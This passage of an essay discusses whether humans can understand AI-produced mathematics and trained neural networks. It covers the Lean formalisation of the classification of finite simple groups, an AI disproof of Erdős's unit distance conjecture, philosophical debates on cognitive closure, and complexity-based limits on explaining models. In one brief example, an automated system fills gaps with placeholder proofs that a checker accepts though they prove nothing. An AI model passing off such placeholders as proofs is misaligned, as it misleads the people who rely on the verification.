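Engineers design things to keep this second requirement small. The rest of a processor depends on its adder to return the correct sum within a certain time, and people who work on other parts can ignore how it does so. Training doesn't necessarily give a neural network such separate parts. A large team could divide the work if people can study the network's parts almost separately, but if every part depends on the details of many others, each member would need to know nearly everything, and adding members wouldn't help much. Researchers have to look inside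 trained networks to find out how far they divide up in this way.

### A proof that no individual has absorbed

Mathematics is a useful test case because mathematicians distinguish between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. The classification of finite simple groups has tested this distinction more than any other theorem.

A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in a row always gives the same result as one of the 24, and each rotation can be undone by one of the 24. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception,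 the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

The list fits on one chart, but proving it complete is extremely hard. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American notes that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, remarks in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that no one mathematician can fully absorb such arguments.

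The mathematicians who built the proof were like a larger version of the microprocessor team. Four experts knew the strategy well enough to write a 350-page overview, and others knew particular parts in detail. They relied on each other's work so heavily that Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the proof as a case study in trust and consensus. But trust can leave gaps, and one important gap reportedly lasted more than 20 years, until mathematicians filled it with two volumes totalling 1,220 pages (reported in Han, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, China Science Daily).

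On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Han describes how quickly this became possible. An earlier team of 15 people took six years to do the same for one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem. Then a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to check four theorems in about seven months. In early September, one of its members still called the full classification very far off. Less than two months later, Axiom's staff had finished it in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents.

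The agents found many mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints and forgotten conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for it and had to reach the result by another route. The theorem was true and the community's trust was mostly justified, but experts had relied for decades on a proof that contained a problem.

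### What a proof checker guarantees

Axiom's agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The author has to write out every definition, the statement of the theorem and every step of the argument. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's basic axioms, the definitions and what came before. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true, unless the kernel has a fault. This holds whether the author was a person or an AI system, and however confident or careless the author was.

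The guarantee covers only the theorem as written. If someone defined prime numbers in a way that included 9, the kernel would accept correct proofs about the wrong numbers. Park describes a similar real failure. An automated system tried to write a recent proof in Lean but lacked some of the mathematics it needed, so it filled the gap with placeholders that the checker accepted even though they proved nothing. Only someone who knew what the definitions should have been could notice this.

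A checked proof also may not help anyone see why a theorem holds. Axiom's proof is 43.1 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would take six years. People who only want to be sure that the classification is correct need to read just its statement and the definitions it uses, and can rely on the kernel for the rest. Those who want to understand the classification would do better to start with the 350-page overview.

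### What people did with an AI's proof

Axiom's agents checked an argument that people had already found. By contrast, OpenAI had announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a famous conjecture that mathematicians had believed for 80 years.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond whose shorter diagonal is also one unit long gives five.

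For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. Because 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², a point away from the edges of the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, those 16 points are each one unit away. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give each point more partners, but the total number of pairs one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε).

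The model found arrangements that break this limit for one particular ε. It treated the grid as a number system and replaced it with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, using methods from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. Nine mathematicians explained and assessed the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

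The companion paper explains why people had missed the idea. Will Sawin shows that replacing the grid with any one number system of this kind only gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that a changing sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered using such a sequence, but found the prospect too daunting. Thomas Bloom adds that anyone who found the idea would have had to doubt a conjecture that Erdős always believed and know a specialised part of number theory.

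These remarks make the episode a good example of the burden of knowledge. Most of the necessary ideas were in print, but most people who worked on the problem didn't know them, and many who knew them had never heard of the problem. Daniel Litt concludes that mathematicians have probably missed some good results because of specialisation. Before the AI succeeded, nobody had a reason to assemble the experts behind the companion paper and ask them to look for a counterexample, but Melanie Matchett Wood believes they could have found it if someone had done so.

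The nine did much more than check the proof. The model's delicate argument balanced many prime numbers against each other, but Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. The group generalized part of the method and traced its ideas to earlier work, some of which the AI's paper hadn't properly cited. Sawin also explained why the method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems. The whole final argument took a few pages and required only a semester or two of graduate number theory. Victor Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been longer.

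Even the authors did not all understand the proof equally well. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He asked Sawin what would have helped an expert discover it.

Other people soon built on the result. The ε in the companion paper is about 6 × 10^−38, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin raised it to 0.014114. Senger also published unfinished work because the disproof had revived interest in the problem. Park argues that the proof became knowledge others could use only because there was a trained community to receive it. He is right that untrained people could not have used it. But experts could already follow the original proof,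 which Bloom calls completely valid and Arul Shankar found well written, so the companion paper probably helped people in other fields most.

Teams have also written the disproof in Lean. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long, but it assumes two older theorems without proof. The team compared its statements of these theorems with the original sources by hand. Another team's version, of roughly 33,000 lines, assumes the same two. Anyone who trusts either version therefore also relies on the mathematicians who proved the older theorems, and on the people who copied the statements to have done so correctly.

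This was a fairly easy case for human understanding. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits of information and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k series. The first hint here might be "Look for a counterexample". Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and thinks the proof of a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a longer one. By this measure, the length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. If even experts needed a very long series of hints to reconstruct an AI proof, that proof would be a much harder test of whether people can absorb what machines discover.

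### Who will be able to read the proofs

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems, but say that solutions are only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight".

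The medallists also describe how a solution normally turns into understanding. Mathematicians give talks about it, simplify it and connect it with other ideas, until ideally a textbook presents it in a way students can follow. The same process shortens the time newcomers need to learn the subject. They fear that AI companies will produce results faster than people can work through them. The companion paper supports this concern, since nine mathematicians worked on one short proof.

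Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others seek understanding because they need it to solve problems, and he doesn't think either group is wrong. In the replies that Proofs and Prompts published, Levent Doğan points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so they can hardly object that machines are good at it. Nguyen argues that expertise was always selective. Mathematicians regularly use theorems they haven't fully understood, and a checked proof by an AI system is another such tool. If interpreting an AI proof takes many people, he thinks this may usefully force people to decide what is worth understanding.

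Nguyen's argument works well for mathematics. A checked theorem stays true whether or not anyone reads its proof, so people can safely leave most proofs unread. It works less well for a neural network, because the parts nobody has read still affect the network's behavior, and no checker has certified them.

Selective understanding also requires people who can read whatever turns out to matter. Park argues that this ability has to be trained and cannot be stored the way a proof can. He doubts that recorded lectures, textbooks and AI tutors could replace the years that students spend learning from experienced mathematicians. He compares this to surgery, which nobody would perform after only watching videos. The comparison is convincing for recordings and fits the evidence that physics students need practice before they can recognise which law applies to a problem. It is weaker for AI tutors,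 which can set problems and correct a student's attempts, and Park offers no evidence on how well they teach advanced mathematics.

Park also reports that American universities are training fewer mathematicians. Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, Chicago announced a 30 per cent reduction, and in 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics. A doctorate usually takes about five years, so if these cuts are widespread, fewer new people will be able to read difficult proofs in the early 2030s, including any produced by AI systems.

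## Whether some things are beyond any human mind

Better teaching and larger teams can only help people understand what a human mind is able to grasp. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of rats, which never learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much training they get. Such a maze might require right turns at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, and so on. Rats have no concept of a prime number and no way to acquire one. Chomsky thinks people must have similar limits. Others think people could eventually understand anything that has an explanation.

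### The argument from biology

Chomsky sorts unanswered questions into problems, which people could solve although they haven't yet, and mysteries, which they never could. A mystery for one species may be easy for another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can't match. He argues that people face mysteries of their own:

1. People are organisms, and their genes let them develop in certain ways.
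2. Genes that make one kind of development possible rule out others. The genes that give us arms and legs prevent us from growing wings.
3. The same is true of mental abilities.
4. So there are things people can't understand, although a differently built mind might find them simple.

Chomsky calls this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology, but extending it from bodies to minds needs a separate argument. A forelimb can't be both an arm and a wing, but it isn't obvious that being able to understand chemistry stops anyone from understanding something else. Chomsky also mentions that people can sometimes match the ants and bees by using instruments, much as they fly without growing wings. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns that vagueness about how our genes constrain science often leads people to conclude, without good reason, that parts of the world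 are beyond our understanding.

The history of physics gives Chomsky better evidence. In *The Mysteries of Nature*, Chomsky (2009) explains that Galileo and his successors thought they understood something when they could imagine a machine that did it, with parts that pushed one another. But Newton's gravity acts across empty space, without anything pushing. Newton found this absurd and looked for a mechanical cause until the end of his life. Later physicists stopped looking. In Chomsky's view, they gave up hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. He thinks gravity may be a permanent mystery.

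Yet by Grimm's test, someone who has learned Newton's theory understands the tides, even if they can't picture what carries the pull of gravity. Newton's contemporaries wanted a mechanical explanation they could picture, but the world may not work that way.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people will never understand how the brain gives rise to consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist, so closure is a limit of the mind and doesn't make the property itself magical.

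McGinn's candidate is the link between the brain and consciousness. When certain cells in your brain are active, you have an experience of yellow, and nobody can say how the one produces the other. He argues that nobody ever will:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious.
2. People could discover this property only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
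3. Examining your own experience doesn't reveal how the brain produces it.
4. The senses show the brain as an object in space, with parts that have shapes and positions. No property of that kind seems able to explain consciousness.
5. Scientists can also infer things they can't perceive, but only when they need them to explain what they do perceive. They never need consciousness to explain the physical events in a brain, so they will never need the property behind it either.
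6. So people will never grasp that property.

This limit would come from how humans form concepts, not from the complexity of the theory. McGinn suspects that the correct theory of consciousness is quite simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He also thinks our descendants would be just as puzzled if they had much larger brains but formed concepts in the same way. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, distinguishes between not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way".

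Most of the argument depends on the claim about what scientists can infer. McGinn supports it with the example of molecules, which people first conceived of as very small versions of ordinary objects. This is much less true of quantum physics, where the central concepts come from mathematics. He accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on the senses or on introspection, and suggests that a mind that used only such concepts to think about the brain and consciousness might solve the problem easily. But he doesn't show that such concepts couldn't help people solve it, as he needs to if people can already form them.

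The claim that no spatial property could explain consciousness is also weak, because it relies mainly on asking readers to try to imagine one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, counts seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's argument. He adds that McGinn describes quite well what a solution would need, a level of description between experience and brain cells, but doesn't check whether anyone is working on it. According to Dennett, cognitive scientists are already developing such a level when they describe the mind as something like software. Whether this could explain experience remains disputed, but anyone who wants to rule it out has to examine it.

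McGinn also argues that a complete theory of consciousness would tell us what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. He thinks no creature can form that concept without having the experience. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it. Even if McGinn is right, his argument would rule out only a theory that covered every kind of mind, and people might still explain their own.

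### What chimpanzees can't learn

A more familiar argument compares humans with other animals. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The reasoning is that every other species has things it can't understand, and human brains evolved as theirs did, to help their owners survive and reproduce, so there are probably things we can't understand either. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that if our ancestors didn't need to understand the whole universe, it would have been wasteful for natural selection to give them brains that could.

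The argument works only if people resemble other animals in the relevant way. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) calls it "pseudo-biological" because it ignores language, the biggest biological difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee has to work out nearly everything for itself, while each person can use what millions of others have discovered. Dennett points out that we can easily understand many ideas that not even the geniuses of our grandparents' generation could have thought of.

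Dennett also finds the animals poor examples of what McGinn describes. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, so it isn't baffled by the answer. People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett therefore asks for one real creature that can definitely understand a question and definitely never understand the answer. McGinn offers an imaginary one, a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. McGinn also mentions children, but they don't meet Dennett's request because they may understand the answer when they grow up.

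This is a good reply to anyone who says a particular question is closed to us, but it is less reassuring about questions nobody has thought of. If monkeys can be closed to electrons without feeling that anything is missing, people could be closed to something in the same way, and the fact that we don't feel baffled would be no evidence that we aren't. Dennett accepts that humans may in principle never be able to understand some things.

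Another of Dennett's arguments is weaker. Chomsky and Fodor hold that people can parse an endless number of sentences, and so presumably understand them. Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best explain consciousness or free will. But parsing a sentence isn't the same as understanding what it explains. People who weren't told the topic of Bransford and Johnson's laundry passage could parse every sentence and still not follow it.

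Chomsky replies to arguments from infinity that people might be able to think infinitely many thoughts and still be unable to think some others. Similarly, there are infinitely many English sentences, and none of them is Greek. The logic is sound, but English speakers can learn Greek, so the example doesn't show a permanent limit.

### People as universal explainers

The opposite view is that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, defended it in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, bases part of the case on how computers work:

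1. An adding machine can only add, because its builders made it for that one job.
2. A universal computer has a small set of basic operations, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. With enough time and memory, it can run any program by combining them.
3. It can therefore imitate any other computer, one step at a time. An old home computer with enough extra memory could run the latest video game, although each picture might take days.
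4. So universal computers can all compute the same things, and they differ only in speed and memory.
5. Thinking is a kind of computation, and the human brain is a universal computer.
6. So people can think anything that any other thinker can, as long as technology makes up for differences in speed and memory.

Deutsch applies this to AI. He argues that any technology that makes machines think faster could also speed up our own thinking. This is his reply to people who worry that machines could become so good at thinking that we would be like insects to them.

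In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers whether aliens might have a special part of the brain for ideas we can't grasp. That part would have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person fitted with it could have those ideas too.

Deutsch's argument also depends on his view, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that all understanding comes from guessing explanations and criticising them, and that every thinking creature must do this in fundamentally the same way. If he is right, an alien could do this faster than we do, but it couldn't use a different method to reach ideas that we can't.

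The claim about computing is the more secure of the two, but a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain or machine has. Pencils and hard drives add storage, but they don't enlarge working memory. A device that did would meet Deutsch's need for more working memory, but his claim would then be about people with altered brains.

A more serious problem is that someone can carry out every step of a program without understanding what it does. In a thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese. By matching symbols and copying out others, he gives perfect answers without knowing a word of Chinese. Simulating every step of the MOS 6502 chip didn't explain how it worked either.

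If a person used pencil and paper to imitate an alien's brain, one signal at a time, the imitated alien might understand its own theory without the person understanding it. Universality in computing therefore doesn't establish that people can understand everything, and Deutsch's conclusion depends on the claim about guessing and criticism. That claim describes how people have often made progress, but it doesn't show that human guesses can reach every true explanation.

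In a national survey, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel also asks whether these adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch replies that they could, except for people with serious brain defects. He thinks the obstacle for the others is what they have learned and what they want to learn. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, and relatives who quickly learned new languages when they had to emigrate.

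Languages are a favourable example because nearly every child learns whichever one they hear, but there has never been a society in which nearly everyone learned quantum computing. Patel also mentions that identical twins raised in different families get similar scores on intelligence tests, which suggests that genes matter. Deutsch suggests that parents may unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share, but he can't say which one. His view is hard to test because he can blame almost any failure to learn on motivation or culture. But even if many people could never learn quantum computing, some have, so we can't use this evidence to work out what is beyond every human mind.

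Deutsch also compares Rees's view to a belief in magic. He argues that if part of the world is permanently beyond explanation, we might as well say that gods control it. But Rees and McGinn don't say that anything lacks an explanation. McGinn insists that consciousness has a natural explanation, but thinks people can't find it. An explanation can be too hard for us without being supernatural, just as quantum theory is too hard for chimpanzees. Scientific American's *Is science infinite* quotes Deutsch's belief that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". He may be right, but the existence of universal computers doesn't prove it.

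### Failing to find a theory and failing to grasp it

People disagree partly because they use one name for several kinds of failure. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set three conditions for McGinn's kind of closure. The obstacle must be in the mind, so a galaxy too far away for its light to reach us doesn't count. It must hold in principle, which excludes lack of time or money. And it must be complete, so that no true theory is possible for us.

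They then distinguish two possible limits on human understanding. People might be unable to produce the true theory of something, or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, is an example of the second. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

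Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing the two. They say he wants to show that people can't reach the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that people feel bewildered when they think about it. This criticism is fair to the part of his argument that asks readers to imagine a property that would remove the mystery, but less fair to his claim about what scientists can infer, which does concern whether they could reach the theory.

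Being unable to picture something is a fairly mild limit. A mathematician who can't picture a tesseract can still explain its properties and work out how they would differ in five dimensions. Intuition can also improve with training. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes how students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics and calculating even trivial results. Experts can often estimate an answer before calculating it, and notice when a result looks wrong. This ability is very close to de Regt's test for whether a theory is intelligible to someone.

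People also build new intuitions out of older ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. The solar system had once been hard to understand too, and Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Boudry and colleagues admit that such comparisons are imperfect, and students later have to unlearn parts of Rutherford's. They also note that the Earth's motion once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) answers that we can get used to mysteries without their going away. He is right that familiarity isn't understanding, but a physicist who can predict a result without calculating it has gained more than familiarity.

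### With and without tools

Whether something is beyond human understanding also depends on what tools people can use. No unaided human can see ultraviolet light, and Dennett doubts that anyone could grasp even long division without something to write on. No climate scientist could work through a model of the atmosphere in their head. These limits are real, but people routinely get past them with detectors, notation and computers.

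It is much harder to show that no human could ever understand something, whatever tools they had. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens see that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time. Our brains have hardly changed since then, but the report would have been wrong, because people invented mathematics and learned to share their work. But curved space-time, like the air conditioner, is an example of a limit people have overcome.

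Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could do that, since nobody knows what people will invent. The demand is a reasonable reply to McGinn, who says that human intelligence will never solve the problem of consciousness. But his inability to prove this doesn't mean that tools will always be enough. Boudry and colleagues accept that one day there may be theories nobody can grasp. They expect scientific progress to gradually become slower and more expensive, and think it unlikely to stop suddenly.

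Tools also differ in how much their users need to understand. Someone who does long division on paper can explain each line and say what would change if one digit were different, while someone who uses a calculator gets the same answer and may understand nothing about how it was reached. So when a person and a machine solve a problem together, we still have to ask which parts the person could explain.

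On the evidence so far, many things are beyond any unaided human, but nobody has shown that any particular thing would remain beyond all humans, whatever tools they had. Deutsch's claim that people could keep up with any AI system depends on tools that would speed up human thought and give it more memory. No existing device lets a person hold hundreds of chunks in mind at once. With their current brains, people could understand every idea in an explanation and still find it too long to follow.

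## Whether a complete explanation can be short enough to read

A language model with 7 billion weights is small by the standards of 2026. A person reading one weight a second, day and night, would need about 222 years to finish. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives a more generous estimate. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits a year without sleep. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Even if engineers round each weight to 4 bits, the model contains 28 billion bits, which would take seven years to read non-stop. Nobody could memorise the weights either, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

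The weights describe the model completely, but nobody would learn how it works by reading them. A readable explanation would have to be far shorter and still account for everything the model does. Several arguments seem to show that no such explanation can exist.

### Who finds a system opaque

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the relevant parts of it, and essentially opaque to a person who, by nature, can't know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because they run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to reproduce.

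San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that opacity comes in degrees, and that a person's abilities may set a minimum level that study can't reduce. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, is most concerned with whoever is responsible for a decision. Neither users nor engineers can follow a language model's steps as they happen, and Schliesser worries that this will make it hard to learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators can study the flight recorder and reassemble the wreckage. Language models have no usable equivalent, because although developers could record every number a model computes, they have no way to make sense of the recording.

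Opacity also depends on which steps count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, all large programs are essentially opaque to everyone, including programs that people understand well. Nobody can follow the billions of steps in a weather forecast, but meteorologists know the equations and can say what would happen if the sea were warmer. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, agrees that simulations contain too many computations for anyone to follow but finds Humphreys's definition too narrow.

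Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Such a computer would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. A person who has the concept of temperature can ignore most of the tape. So people can understand a process without knowing all its steps, as long as a short description covers them.

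### Short code and long results

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks that do complicated things have a complete description short enough to read. The training code is short, but they think the trained network may be impossible to compress into anything a person could learn.

Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, will never lose. Go has perhaps 10^1600 reasonably likely games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a long tail, so however many a player learns, the remaining ones would still improve their game considerably.

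Lillicrap and Kording also report that, as of 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could read that many in about 28 hours, at one a second. But length is only part of the difficulty, since even these smaller networks make no sense to people, according to Lillicrap and Kording.

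A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas well even though it contains an enormous number of atoms. Lillicrap and Kording argue that brains are different, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The neurons of a trained network are also far from interchangeable. The modular addition network has a short description, but the task it performs is also simple to describe. Lillicrap and Kording expect no short description to be possible when the task involves many particulars, such as the many unrelated facts people know about balloons.

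Go doesn't fit this explanation very well, because its rules fit on about a page. AlphaZero learned Go as it learned chess, by playing against itself. All the complexity in its weights came from a short program that ran for a long time. In one sense, that program is a short description of the weights, although it doesn't help anyone understand them.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of text or data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The digits 01 repeated a million times make two million characters, but a one-line program can print them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

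Counting proves that some data can't be compressed. There are 2^n different strings of n bits, but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one string has no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and changing the programming language changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate the exact complexity of every string, but the length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on that string's complexity.

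By this measure, AlphaZero's weights are simple, because a short program containing the rules of the game, the training code and the starting value for its random numbers would produce all the weights. A program could produce a language model's weights in the same way, but it would also have to contain the training text, which is enormous.

AlphaZero shows that something can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be very hard to understand. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a paper by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, which likewise says that Kolmogorov complexity captures "the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them". High complexity is more informative, because if no short program can produce a text, no short explanation of it can be complete.

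### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang use Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on explaining AI. They show that four things can't all be true at once: the task is complex, the model does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough for people to interpret. In simplified form, their inequality is:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] − small terms

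X is a prompt and Y is a desirable answer to it. E means the average over the prompts and answers that occur in practice. The other quantities are all in bits:

- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The quantity −log Q(Y|X) is called the log perplexity, and it is low when the model performs well. If the model gives the answer a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits, and if the model is certain of the answer, it is zero.
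- The explanation is a text about how the model responds to one prompt. It is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, as precisely as anyone likes. Each character of plain English text counts as up to 7 bits.
- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the answer, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the prompt. If the task is to repeat the prompt, it is close to zero.
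- The small terms are a constant that is the same for every model, and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length. For an explanation of 1,000 bits, the logarithmic term is about 20 bits.

The proof relies on the fact that someone with a complete explanation can calculate the probability of every answer. They can give each answer a code, with shorter codes for more likely answers, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. An answer with a probability of 1/8 gets a code about 3 bits long. The explanation, the answer's code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that prints the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

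For example, suppose there is only one prompt, and the right answer is a particular list of 1,000 coin tosses that no program can compress. A model could know all of the list, part of it or none of it:

| What the model knows | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None of the tosses | 1,000 bits | Close to zero |
| The first 600 tosses | 400 bits | About 600 bits |
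| All the tosses | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits |

The explanation of the first model can be just that all lists are equally likely. The explanation of the last model has to contain the whole list in some form, because otherwise nobody could work out the model's answer from it. In every case the two columns add up to about 1,000 bits, so a complete explanation has to include whatever information the model contains about the tosses.

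### How long the explanation has to be

The theorem is correct, but the minimum length it sets for explaining the answer to a single prompt is low. C(Y|X) can exceed the answer's length by at most a constant, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. For a 500-word answer, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read.

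Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single prompt. This is true, but it raises the minimum length only to that of the model's longest answer. Even if a model could write a 100,000-word book in one go, the minimum set by the theorem would be no longer than that book. The book would take about seven hours to read, whereas the weights would take years.

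We get a stronger limit if we treat a long list of questions as one prompt and the list of answers as one answer. Suppose a model is certain of the right answers to a million unrelated questions, and each answer contains 20 bits of information. A complete explanation of the model then needs at least 20 million bits, or about two days of non-stop reading. With a billion such questions, it needs 20 billion bits, which would take five years to read.

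The length of a complete explanation depends on how much unrelated information the model has learned. Nobody knows how much that is, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating the complexity of a real task. They reason that the complexity is probably high because programs wrote poorly until language models became very large. Such figures are uncertain for people too. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know anything from a few bytes to several megabytes about each. This knowledge would take about five hours to read at ten bytes per object, and about 60 years at one megabyte.

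People may not need to read all of a complete explanation, just as they can understand how a dictionary works and look up words without reading it from beginning to end. Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing an account of the brain similarly into compact principles and data that can't be compressed. If an account of a language model could be divided this way, a person could learn how the model stores, finds and combines facts, and look up individual facts when needed. That person could do well on a test of predicting the effects of changes to the model. But some of the data that can't be compressed might consist of rules for making judgements, as Lillicrap and Kording think it does in Go, and a person couldn't simply look those rules up one at a time.

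The limit would also rise if the explanation had to reproduce what happens inside the model. Suzuki and Wang point out that their theorem covers this case if we count the internal values as part of the answer. But such an explanation would be like one that predicts the voltage on every wire of a calculator, which a person doesn't need in order to understand how the calculator carries the 1.

Complete faithfulness is also a very demanding standard, because the explanation has to give the exact probability of every possible answer, including nonsense that the model would almost never write. The theorem doesn't cover explanations that get each probability right to the nearest hundredth, and Suzuki and Wang leave such cases to future work. They also prove that a simple model with a short explanation can predict some arbitrarily complex environments almost as well as possible. In their example,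 the complications change the probabilities of just two outcomes by a tiny amount. No one knows whether something similar is true of human language. Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments and companies should plan for explanations that are never completely faithful.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy makes broader claims about superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person. He argues that some of their decisions are unexplainable, because no explanation of them can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that some are incomprehensible, because no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of them. He accepts that neither claim applies to simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

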